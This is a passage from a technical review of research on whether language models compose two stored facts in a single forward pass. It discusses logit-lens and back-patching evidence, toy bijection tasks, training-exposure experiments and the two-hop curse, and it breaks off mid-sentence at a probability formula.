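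Yang and colleagues tested the first hop by comparing prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is". Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", so "Stevie" should get a higher logit-lens score at the end of that song's description than at the end of the other's. In the most favourable layer, it did for 71% of the questions in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, against 50% by chance. The word "Superstition" alone might make "Stevie" more likely, so they also changed the relation, for example from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". The correct relation raised the bridge entity's score in 63% of cases in the smallest model and 76% in the largest.

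For the second hop, Yang and colleagues changed a hidden state x slightly in the direction that most increases the bridge entity's score:

new x = x + α × (gradient of the bridge entity's score),

where α sets the size of the change. They then checked whether a very small change of this kind made the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt more similar to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If so, strengthening the bridge entity made the model draw more on what it knows about Stevie Wonder. This happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of the questions for the three models, from smallest to largest, again in the best layer and against 50% by chance.

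The evidence for the first hop was substantial and grew with model size, while the evidence for the second hop was weaker and did not grow. The second-hop evidence is also weaker than the percentages might suggest, because a question counts toward them even if the predictions move only very slightly in the right direction. But Yang and colleagues changed one layer at a time, so they could have missed computations spread over several layers.

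Results differed greatly between question types, which the averages do not show. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model showed both signs together in more than 64% of questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. All three models showed strong evidence of both hops on questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, but almost none on other types.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their circuit may explain these results. In their network, the second hop depends on which facts training has placed in the upper layers. If the same holds for Llama 2, adding parameters could improve the first hop without changing the second much. This is plausible, but Yang and colleagues didn't know which facts Llama 2 had seen in composed form, so their results can't confirm it.

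### Back-patching and the late second hop

Biran and colleagues looked for the layers at which each step happens. They read the bridge entity from hidden states at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and the answer from hidden states at the last word of the prompt ("is"). In all six models, the bridge entity on average first appeared in an earlier layer than the answer. They also found signs that information passes from the song title to the last word, mostly in the middle layers. In one test, they blocked attention between these two positions across seven layers at a time to see whether the model stopped giving the right answer.

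They suspected that many failures happen because the model finds the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. To test this, they introduced back-patching, which sends a hidden state through some of the layers again:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at one position after a later layer, such as layer 20.
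2. Run the same prompt again, but replace the state at the same position after an earlier layer, such as layer 8, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.

The saved state now goes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. If it contains John Lennon, and the model can look up his spouse at layer 10, the lookup can succeed this time.

Biran and colleagues applied back-patching to questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately. The layer numbers in the table are averages over questions the model answered correctly, and the last two columns give the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrected.

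| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity first appears | Answer first appears | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

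Patching at the last word is the better test of a late second hop. In Llama 2 13B, patches there worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as we would expect if the second lookup had started too late. Patches at the song title worked best when the saved state came from the lower layers, where the model finds the performer, so they may have repaired the first hop instead.

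These repair rates probably overstate how many failures come from a late second hop. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. They don't report how often a similar search with unrelated hidden states would succeed, so it's hard to know how many repairs happened by chance. They also say back-patching isn't yet practical for answering questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

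The timing of the bridge entity only modestly supports their explanation. In four of the six models, it appeared later in questions the model got wrong than in those it got right. The difference was three layers in Llama 3 8B but only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the questions the model got wrong.

### How much the shared order supports

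Biran and colleagues describe the circuit that Wang and colleagues found as similar to their own, and they present their results as further evidence of latent two-hop reasoning in large models with real facts and ordinary pretraining. They don't claim that the small network's circuit predicts the large models' circuits in detail, and they expect that other routes to the answer exist. The parallel supports the limited conclusion that a sequential route through the bridge entity exists in some pretrained models for some questions.

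The order of the two steps adds little support for this view, because any transformer that composes facts in sequence has to find the bridge entity first. A small and a large model can share this order even if their circuits have little else in common. The large models' apparent use of the bridge entity is more informative, because they could have memorised the composed answers instead, and some correct answers do come with no detectable bridge entity.

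Biran and colleagues' data also give a reason to doubt that every answer follows the two-stage route. At the last word of the prompt, the bridge entity first appeared in a later layer than the answer, on average, in three of the six models. In Llama 3 70B, the averages were layer 35.2 for the bridge entity and 30.7 for the answer. These averages come from different sets of questions, because the method doesn't recover both entities every time, so they don't show that the order reversed within any one question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether large models follow such hop-by-hop circuits at all.

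A more distinctive prediction concerns where facts are stored. If the small network's mechanism carries over, a pretrained model should have a usable copy of "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" in its upper layers only if that fact served as a second hop often enough in training. Testing this requires controlling the training data, or at least having a record of it, and intervening on the layers that perform the second lookup. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Biran and colleagues tested how the facts' role in training affected their models.

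## The view that the small-model mechanism does not carry over

The two-stage circuit found in small networks may be a poor guide to pretrained models for two reasons. First, stored facts differ from toy functions in ways that affect how hard they are to compose and how easily a model can answer correctly without composing them. Second, researchers often find no sign of the intermediate step inside pretrained models, even when the answer is correct.

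### How bijections differ from stored facts

The table compares the bijection task of Ramesh and colleagues with two-hop questions about facts. The last column shows how each difference would probably mislead someone who used the toy results to predict a large model's performance. These entries are inferences from how the tasks work. Some have experimental support, and the others are informed guesses.

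| Feature | Bijections | Stored facts | Prediction from the toy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the function | Its own token | Varied wording | Too optimistic |
| Amount of practice | A few functions, used constantly | Very many facts, often rare | Probably too optimistic |
| Inputs that share an output | None for any one function | Common | Too pessimistic about accuracy |
| Guessable answers | No, all symbols are equally likely | Often | Too pessimistic about accuracy |
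| Length of names | One token | Often several tokens | Slightly too optimistic |

In the toy task, a single token specifies which function to apply. A large model has to infer the function from wording such as "performer of", "sung by" or "who recorded", so it can fail before it reaches either lookup. Khandelwal and Pavlick's usual prompts don't name the functions, so the model has to infer them from ten worked examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the compositionality gap shrank faster as models got larger, so some of the original failures probably came from misidentifying the task.

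The toy network also gets far more practice. In the five-slot experiments, each pass through the training data uses each entry of each bijection about 12,000 times, whereas a large model may see an obscure fact only a handful of times. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied how much practice two-hop generalisation needs. They trained small GPT-2 models on random functions of the form

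answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

In the running example, x₁ and x₂ would be "Imagine" and "performer of", and x₃ would be "spouse of". Chang and colleagues propose that a network learns to treat two inputs as interchangeable when they repeatedly lead to the same answer. For example, "Imagine" and "Jealous Guy" have the same performer, so questions about the performer's spouse or birthplace have the same answer for both songs. After training on enough of these shared answers, the network can answer a new question about one song from what it learned about the other.

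Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of shared contexts, k, that supported such a substitution. Combinations with little support improved late, even after very long training, and those with no support stayed at chance. Chang and colleagues also prove that, for a network that learns in this way, the number of training examples needed for perfect generalisation grows roughly as

nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

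and n is the number of possible tokens. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters left the exponent about the same. A task with ten symbols therefore probably makes composition look easier than it is for rare facts. There is also an effect in the other direction, because a network can cheaply memorise every composition of a few bijections but not every combination of real facts. Training on real facts may therefore favour composition more strongly.

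### When many inputs share an answer

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested how well the direct format works when functions can give different inputs the same output. They trained small transformers on chains of two to six functions and held out some of the chains. With six random bijections, accuracy on the held-out chains was exactly 0% at every length. With six text functions, such as sorting letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most frequent letter, accuracy was often high.

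The networks succeeded mostly because different chains of text functions can do the same thing. For instance, sorting a string's letters doesn't change which letter is most frequent. Pruthi and colleagues counted two chains as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. Accuracy on held-out chains of six functions was 4% when none had an equivalent in the training data and 70% when all did. So the networks mostly reused functions they had already learned under a different description, and rarely composed new ones. Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained model, showed the same pattern after fine-tuning.

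Pruthi and colleagues also think this explains why accuracy in Ramesh and colleagues' direct-format experiments was low but not zero. Those experiments included the identity function, which creates equivalent chains, and averaged accuracy over both training and new compositions. If they are right, the models generalized even less than the reported accuracy suggests.

But invertibility can't fully explain that failure. Different bijections can send different symbols to the same result, so the training data still contain evidence about which pairs of function and symbol are interchangeable. In the two-bijection experiment, each result came from 25 such pairs, and any two first functions appeared with about 16 of the same second functions. The network failed to generalise even though that seems like enough evidence by Chang and colleagues' account.

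Real questions also allow lucky guesses. Toyota makes the Alphard and has its headquarters in the city of Toyota, so a model that repeats the company's name gets the headquarters right. Khandelwal and Pavlick removed such cases when they examined hidden states, but not when they measured the compositionality gap. A large model could therefore score higher than the toy mechanism predicts without being any better at composition, so tests that exclude shortcuts are more informative than raw accuracy.

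Name length probably matters least. A model may need several layers to combine the tokens of "Heartbreak Hotel" before it can look up the performer, which leaves fewer layers for the second hop. But the small network that learned to compose facts still generalised when names were split into two tokens, though it took longer.

These biases don't all have the same direction, and nobody knows their relative sizes, so comparing accuracy is a poor test of whether the mechanism carries over. Hidden states provide more direct evidence.

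### Correct answers with no visible bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result f(x) in the hidden states of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. They could analyse 12 of their 18 tasks, because the other six had fewer than ten examples for which the model got both the single hops and the composition right. They applied the logit lens at each layer and gave the intermediate result a score of

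1 / (its rank).

The score is 1 if the intermediate result ranks first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. Each example receives its highest score at any layer. In tasks where the model could also apply the functions in the other order, the intermediate result from that order counts too.

The clearest contrast was between the Spanish antonym task, which turns "bogus" into "auténtico", and the task of giving the birth year of a film's director. The English opposite was visible in nearly every example, but the director's name almost never was. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first kind of processing compositional and the second direct. Even similar tasks could differ. When the model had to add a number and then double the result, how visible the intermediate step was depended on whether the number was 10 or 100.

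Individual examples were also mostly clearly of one kind or the other. In 82% of examples, the intermediate result either never reached the top ten in any layer (a highest score below 0.1) or ranked first or second in at least one (a highest score of at least 0.5). In four other models, the figure ranged from 77% to 85%.

Patching gives some support to this division. When hidden states were moved between the Spanish and German antonym tasks, the model's answer partly followed the inserted intermediate word, so the visible word did affect the result. Khandelwal and Pavlick ran the same kind of test on tasks that go from a product to its maker's headquarters or chief executive. The patches had smaller effects there, especially on examples with no visible intermediate result. But this method needs two tasks with the same first step, and there is none to pair with the film task, so the evidence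 for the clearest case of direct processing comes from decoding alone.

### Could the bridge be there in another form?

The bridge entity might still be present in a form the logit lens misses, as can happen in Chang and colleagues' small networks. Inputs with the same intermediate value produced similar hidden states, and causal tests showed that the networks relied on this grouping. But the hidden states didn't necessarily resemble the output vector for the intermediate value, so the lens could miss it. This might be less common in large models, which often have to output the names of film directors, whereas the small networks only had to output final answers.

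The difference between the antonym and film tasks might also arise partly because the intermediate result is easier to read in the antonym task. An antonym is usually one common word, but a director's name usually takes several tokens, and the lens reads only the first, such as "Martin" for Martin Scorsese. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a second method, which inserts a hidden state into a prompt made of repeated words and checks which word the model produces next. The results were broadly similar, but this method also reads only one token, so it doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

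Khandelwal and Pavlick left the names of f and g out of their prompts to avoid pushing the model towards composition. This may also have encouraged direct processing. The Imagine question names both relations, so the model doesn't have to infer them from examples and might compose more often. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested explicit instructions only for their effect on accuracy, so their results don't show whether naming the relations makes composition more common.

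Another kind of evidence for this view is the order in which entities become readable. If a model completes one hop before the next, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that the answer often became readable at the last token as early as the bridge entity did at the subject of the question, or earlier. At the last token, the answer was also easier to recover than the intermediate entities. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict hop-by-hop circuit. But a model may start using an entity before that entity becomes readable, and an early trace of the answer could come from a memorised link that operates alongside the two-hop route.

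### A mixture of routes

Direct processing in some cases doesn't rule out composition in others, and Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models use both. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on prompts much like theirs, with worked examples that never mention the bridge. In one task, the model was given a place such as Oshawa and had to name the capital of its country. It appeared to infer the country first, and a small set of attention heads was responsible for this step. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) similarly describes attention heads in multilingual models that carry an already resolved bridge entity to the final answer.

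Small networks also answer directly before they learn the two-stage route. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports logit-lens results that support this. Early in training, the answer was visible while the bridge entity was still unclear. The direct answers in Llama 3 could therefore be an earlier stage of the same process, or they could be permanent if memorisation works well enough for common facts.

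The results on geometry suggest when a model might skip the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector t to the input's vector takes a model close to the answer:

vector for g(f(x)) ≈ vector for x + t.

They estimated t from 100 examples of each task and checked it on the rest. The better this approximation worked, the less often the intermediate result was visible (r² = 0.65 across tasks). They suggest that pretraining can give a model a simple representation of the whole mapping from film to birth year, so it doesn't need to compute the two steps separately.

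The correlation covers only 12 tasks, and it fell to r² = 0.30 with the second decoding method. Some of it may also be explained more simply by how Khandelwal and Pavlick judged the approximation, which was by how closely its direction matched the answer's vector. If the vectors for different years point in similar directions, one fixed vector could score well without distinguishing 1942 from 1971. The film task would then look like a simple mapping even if the model couldn't solve it that way.

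### What size changes

On four representative tasks, the compositionality gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter one. In the open OLMo 2 models, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The improvements got smaller as the models grew, and the gap did not shrink between Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned 405B version.

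This trend doesn't show that larger models compose more. They may be getting more answers right by direct processing, since accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate step was visible. The trend is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the small-model prediction that size won't fix two-hop failures.

The gap also includes failures not caused by the limits of a single forward pass. Khandelwal and Pavlick let two reasoning models write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. If a model still fails after writing out its reasoning, the fixed order of its layers is unlikely to be the main cause. It may have inferred the wrong functions from the examples.

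### Predicting errors from geometry

A later study found a regularity that holds in both small and large models, although it concerns errors rather than circuits. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, propose that a model is more likely to fail when it represents the parts of a problem by vectors that point in similar directions, because later layers then struggle to separate them. For a two-hop question, their measure of interference reduces to

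interference = |cos(angle between the two hops' vectors)| / 2.

For example, they took one vector from a prompt about the author of *1984* and another from a prompt about George Orwell's birth year. They then used the angle between the two vectors to predict whether the model would correctly give the birth year of the author of *1984*, without running it on that question.

Lu and colleagues first tested the idea on small transformers trained to follow artificial commands such as "jump twice", and found that greater interference generally went with more errors. They then tested it on Llama 3 3B, mostly with Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, and used only questions for which the model got both single hops right. Ranking these questions by interference identified failures better than chance, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.873, compared with 0.784 for a random order. Results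 were similar for two other large models.

Interference only weakly predicts correctness on individual questions, with a correlation of −0.21. This result also depends on first subtracting the average vector for each cluster of similar prompts. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18.

This is a counterexample to the view that nothing learned from small models carries over. But it doesn't support the two-stage circuit in particular. The prompt for the second hop already names George Orwell, so the method can't show whether the model retrieves him when it answers the composed question.

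Lu and colleagues also trained small networks on identical data from different random starting points and kept the 75 that made enough errors to analyse. For each network, they ranked all 75 sets of interference scores from worst to best at predicting its errors. The network's own scores ranked only 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. Other networks' scores therefore worked almost as well, which suggests that the shared training data determined much of the pattern.

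## The view that only the training conditions carry over

Toy experiments could help predict a large model's failures even if they are a poor guide to its circuits. On this middle view, they show what training data a transformer needs before it can compose facts without writing out the intermediate step, and a large model needs the same kind of data whatever circuit it learns. The main prediction is that a model can recall each of two facts and still fail to combine them, unless those facts appeared in composed examples during training.

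This view is plausible only if there is some reason to expect different circuits to require the same training conditions. One possible reason is that memorisation also depends on composed examples. A model can only memorise "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono" if its training text contains that statement or something close to it. But this also means that a benefit from exposure to composed examples is consistent with almost any account of how the model works. A more specific prediction follows from the two-stage circuit: exposure should matter more for the second fact than for the first.

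### Four kinds of question

Testing the narrower prediction requires varying the exposure of each fact separately. Suppose a model has learned who performed "Imagine" and whom John Lennon married. Its training data may have included composed examples that use both facts, only the first, only the second, or neither. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests all four cases. In the labels, I stands for in-distribution (exposed) and O for out-of-distribution (unexposed).

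| First fact (Imagine → John Lennon) | Second fact (John Lennon → Yoko Ono) | Label | Did the model learn to answer new questions of this kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | II | Yes |
| Unexposed | Exposed | OI | Yes, but later |
| Exposed | Unexposed | IO | No |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | OO | No |

Ye and colleagues used almost the same set-up as Wang and colleagues, and their model likewise memorised its training data before it learned to answer new combinations of exposed facts. After much longer training, which took up to three weeks, it learned to use unexposed facts in the first hop but never in the second.

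In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second hop of every composed training question but still allowed them in the first hop. The model then failed on test questions that needed these facts in the second hop, while its accuracy on other questions stayed the same. So exposure in one role doesn't carry over to the other. Training on other questions with the same second hop was enough for the model to answer a test question it hadn't seen. Partway through training, it was also more accurate on facts that had served as second hops more often.

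Even in the first hop, the model did not always learn to use unexposed facts. It did when they made up 20% of all facts, but not when they made up 50% or 70%. The way the model represents the bridge entity, discussed in a later section, may explain why it uses unexposed facts more easily in the first hop than in the second.

The same pattern appeared with three hops, where the model could use an unexposed fact only in the first hop. Ye and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the two-hop data. It went through the same stages, although its accuracy with unexposed first facts fluctuated a lot. They don't report its accuracy with unexposed second facts, so this run doesn't show whether a larger model can overcome the main failure.

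These limits seem specific to latent reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites an experiment on the same kind of data in which training on written-out steps gave almost 100% accuracy when both facts were unexposed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a related result for bijections in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They trained a one-layer transformer to write out every step and left some facts out of its worked chains. The model was more accurate on chains that needed those facts when it trained on a mixture of single facts and worked chains than when it trained on either alone.

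### A hundred thousand invented biographies

Ye and colleagues used single-token symbols, so their results might not hold for ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested exposure with written biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a birth city, plus one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question asks where someone's friend was born.

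Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person's friends and enemies in the same group as them. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on everyone's biography, but added composed sentences about only one group. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of that group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the other group.

They tried nine ways of adding to the biographies. Some additions were English sentences and others were structured records with labels for the entity, relation and value. Some named the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and others left it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters).

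| Composed examples in training | Two-hop, exposed people | Two-hop, unexposed people | Single facts, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| English, friend not named | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| English, friend named | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Records, friend not named | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Records, friend named | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| All four of these | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

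Two-hop accuracy for unexposed people never rose above 0.02. This is weak evidence in some rows, because the added sentences displaced ordinary biographies and the model forgot many of the single facts. A Llama-style model of the same size gives a cleaner comparison. With records that left out the friend's name, it got 99% of single facts right for unexposed people, but it answered only 1% of two-hop questions correctly for them, compared with 77% for exposed people.

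Sentences that named the friend didn't help on their own, probably because they don't require latent composition. The name "Delia Crane" appears before the model has to predict "Ashford", so the model only has to look up where she was born. The sentence never trains it to get from Marcus Halloway to Ashford without her name, which the test requires. Karmim and colleagues give a similar explanation. They also suggest that named and unnamed versions reinforce each other, but the evidence for this is mixed. Adding the named sentences in English raised GPT-2's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.68 but lowered the Llama-style model's from 0.69 to 0.58.

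Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure is necessary for latent composition. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the composed sentences covered the whole exposed group, including the people they kept for testing. The training text therefore probably contained many of the answers, and the model could have recalled "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" without composing anything. The model would then fail on unexposed people because it had no such sentences to recall.

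Two other results point towards recall. In the best condition, the model answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly when it got both single facts right, lower than its overall accuracy of 76%. A model that composes the two facts should do better when it knows both. The two figures may come from different fine-tuning runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at about 1% to 2%, even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added sentences taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of composing facts.

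The experiment also compares only people with both facts exposed and people with neither, so it can't test whether the second hop is harder than the first. Karmim and colleagues trained models of up to 774 million parameters, but they trained the larger ones without composed sentences. Those models failed too, so size alone didn't produce composition. The results don't show whether a larger model would extend what it learns from composed sentences to new people.

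### How much exposure is enough?

Even when every fact is exposed, the model may need many composed examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the number needed grows with the number of hops. They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, using 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They looked for the smallest training set that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions.

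| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (smallest tested) | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The number of questions needed rose tenfold with each extra hop. Yao and colleagues call this exponential growth, although the claim is based on only three chain lengths. The share of possible questions needed fell, so the model was generalising more widely from its examples as the chains got longer. Accuracy also rose abruptly, from 6% with 1 million four-hop questions to 100% with 2 million.

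The cause seems to be the number of ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 20² = 400 two-hop combinations and 20⁴ = 160,000 four-hop ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops of a four-hop question, 400 combinations remained and 20,000 training questions were enough again. The chain still had four facts, so its length wasn't the main problem.

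The order of training also mattered. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. A mixture was enough in the earlier theoretical result on permutations, so that result may not extend to facts stored in the weights.

For two-hop questions, another measure of exposure is the ratio of composed facts to single facts. The small networks of Wang and colleagues generalised faster when this ratio was higher. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to apply this finding to real facts. They put the minimum ratio for generalisation at about 3.6, but their Wikipedia-based question set started at about 0.5.

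Sparse data can make the minimum impossible to reach. Suppose there are N entities with b facts each, and every fact leads to another of these entities. There are Nb single facts, and each can continue in b ways, so the ratio is at most

(N × b × b) / (N × b) = b.

If entities have two facts each on average, the ratio can't exceed about two. Abramov and colleagues therefore used a language model to generate extra facts, some of them false, and trained GPT-2 Small for hundreds of thousands of steps. Their main result is almost 100% accuracy on questions that compare two entities, which Wang and colleagues' network also handled more easily than two-hop questions. Because the result is for comparison questions, it doesn't show that the ratio predicts two-hop composition of real facts.

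### Adding facts after the circuit has formed

If a model has truly learned to compose facts, it should be able to use a new fact as soon as it learns it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transformers that share weights between layers and had already learned to compose unexposed facts.

The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts together with 8,000 old facts and the composed questions that used only those old facts. The networks could use the new facts in the first hop almost immediately, but not in the second, even though the logit lens showed that they had found the right bridge entity. Using the new facts in the second hop required either another long period of training or many more composed examples that included them.

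Ye and colleagues found the same asymmetry, but missing copies of facts in the upper layers are a less obvious explanation here, because the layers share their weights. This supports the middle view, since it suggests the training condition can carry over to a different architecture. The asymmetry may also be relevant to facts that developers add to a large model by fine-tuning, although ordinary language models don't share weights between layers, and He and colleagues don't claim their results extend to them.

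He and colleagues also found that good accuracy can hide differences between networks. One network was trained on extra composed questions that used the unexposed facts only in the second hop. It became accurate on the original test, but the logit lens didn't show the right bridge entity as it computed its answers. It then failed to compose new facts with old ones. They call this "fake grokking". The logit lens might have missed the bridge entity, but the later failure is a separate reason to think the network had learned something less general.

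### Does a fact have to appear in a composed question?

The strict claim that every second-hop fact needs exposure in composed questions has a counterexample. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, noticed that in the toy data, a single fact always starts at the first position, whereas the second lookup happens one position later. They therefore showed every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front:

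placeholder, John Lennon, spouse of → Yoko Ono.

An ordinary eight-layer transformer with this training composed unexposed facts perfectly, although it had never seen them in a composed question. But it failed on these facts when they were the only ones shown in the new format, and it failed on everything when the researchers removed all composed questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the exposed facts connect the new format to the composition the model has already learned.

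The perfect score came from a small dataset of 200 entities and 20 relations. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the improvement was only partial by the end of training. The authors expect longer training to complete it but didn't test this.

If the result holds up, the condition is less demanding than Karmim and colleagues propose. Training has to present the second fact in a form that the model's second lookup can use, and composed questions are one way to do that. Ordinary text might also do it, since "John Lennon's spouse" can appear anywhere in a document. But varying the position of facts can't be sufficient in general, because Karmim and colleagues also shuffled the order of facts in their biographies and the model still failed on unexposed people.

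### What ordinary text might supply

Real documents also put related facts close together. A page about "Imagine" may mention both John Lennon and Yoko Ono without stating the composed fact. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this kind of co-occurrence can replace composed examples.

An experiment by Balesni and colleagues suggests that training conditions can sometimes carry over to pretrained models. The two-hop curse was weaker in Llama 3 8B when the two invented facts shared a fine-tuning document, though unrelated text between the facts could lower the model's accuracy. Most of the toy studies lack such evidence from a pretrained model. However, when both facts share a document, the source entity is already in the text when the model learns to predict the target. The model could learn a direct link between the source and the target and skip the bridge entity.

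Another difference is that real pretraining trains a model to predict every token, whereas many toy experiments, including those by Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, train it to predict only the answer. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares the two methods on the same data. A standard eight-layer transformer got at most 1.2% of questions about unexposed facts right with either method, so it still failed, as the toy experiments predicted, when trained to predict every token.

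The predictions of success were less robust. Zhang and Chen built networks that run the same layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second run as if it were an input word. One version reached 99% to 100% on unexposed facts when it had to predict only the answer, but stayed at or below 1% when it had to predict every token. This is probably because, in a sentence such as "Imagine's performer's spouse is Yoko Ono", next-token training makes the network predict "spouse" at the position where it should work out "John Lennon". When Zhang and Chen removed that target, accuracy rose to between 81% and 98%, although it later fell again. Another version learned to compose unexposed facts while predicting every token, but in most runs it then lost much of this ability, even though it still remembered both facts.

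This complicates the middle view, because a list of the necessary data isn't enough if the training objective changes what a model learns from that data. It doesn't undermine every toy result, since Yao and colleagues trained their models on all tokens and still got perfect accuracy for exposed facts.

The most direct way to test the view on a pretrained model is to search its training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* did part of this for OLMo 7B, whose training data are public. It found some two-hop questions that the model answered correctly even though the source and target entities never appeared together in any training sequence, so the model can't have copied the answers from a composed sentence that named both. But there were too few cases to analyse statistically, and the search looked for pairs of entities, not for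 the roles that each fact played. It therefore doesn't show whether the second fact in each case served as a second hop in many other sentences, as the middle view predicts, or in none.

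## Are the facts stored in the wrong layers?

The bijection networks and the network that learned to compose facts can't answer a two-hop question in one forward pass if they can look up the second fact only in earlier layers than the first. If large models fail for the same reason, storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second should fix the problem. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested this on pretrained models.

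Their paper exists in two versions with different conclusions. The 2024 version, *The Two-Hop Curse*, reported a complete failure to compose separately learned facts and suggested that latent reasoning "might be fundamentally limited" in current models. The authors withdrew that version as too strong. The November 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, still reports the failure for two invented facts, but it also describes a case where composition works and calls language models "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning.

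### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on their 693 invented chains. In one chain, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They wrote each fact in 30 different ways so that the models would learn the fact and not just one wording of it. For the 450 exposed chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with a chain of thought.

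The test questions came from the unexposed chains, and each model saw 20 worked examples before each question. Llama and Qwen could produce only words from the list of possible answers, so they couldn't fail by wording a correct answer badly. All four models still performed at chance when they had to answer directly. They did well when they could write out the intermediate step, which shows that they had learned the facts.

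Accuracy alone could miss partial knowledge, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss was about the same when they shuffled the answers among the questions, so the models gave "Showing" no higher a probability for Russ than for anyone else. Llama stayed at chance whether it was trained on single facts alone, on single facts and direct answers to two-hop questions, or on the full mixture.

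Small networks also fail when neither fact appeared in a composed example, so this result fits their behaviour. But it doesn't show whether more suitable training could have built the small-model circuit in these larger models. The training data contained 450 composed facts and 900 single facts about the same chains, a ratio of 0.5, whereas Abramov and colleagues put the minimum for generalisation at about 3.6. Llama and Qwen were also trained on the data only once and without weight decay, whereas long training and weight decay both helped the small network of Wang, Yue and colleagues. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge the low ratio, but point out that ordinary pretraining may not reach the higher one either. Their models probably had to rely on whatever ability to compose facts they had gained from pretraining.

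### What a random order would predict

Balesni and colleagues argue that bad luck with layers can't fully explain results at chance. If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time. For a model with L layers and one layer per fact, the exact probability is

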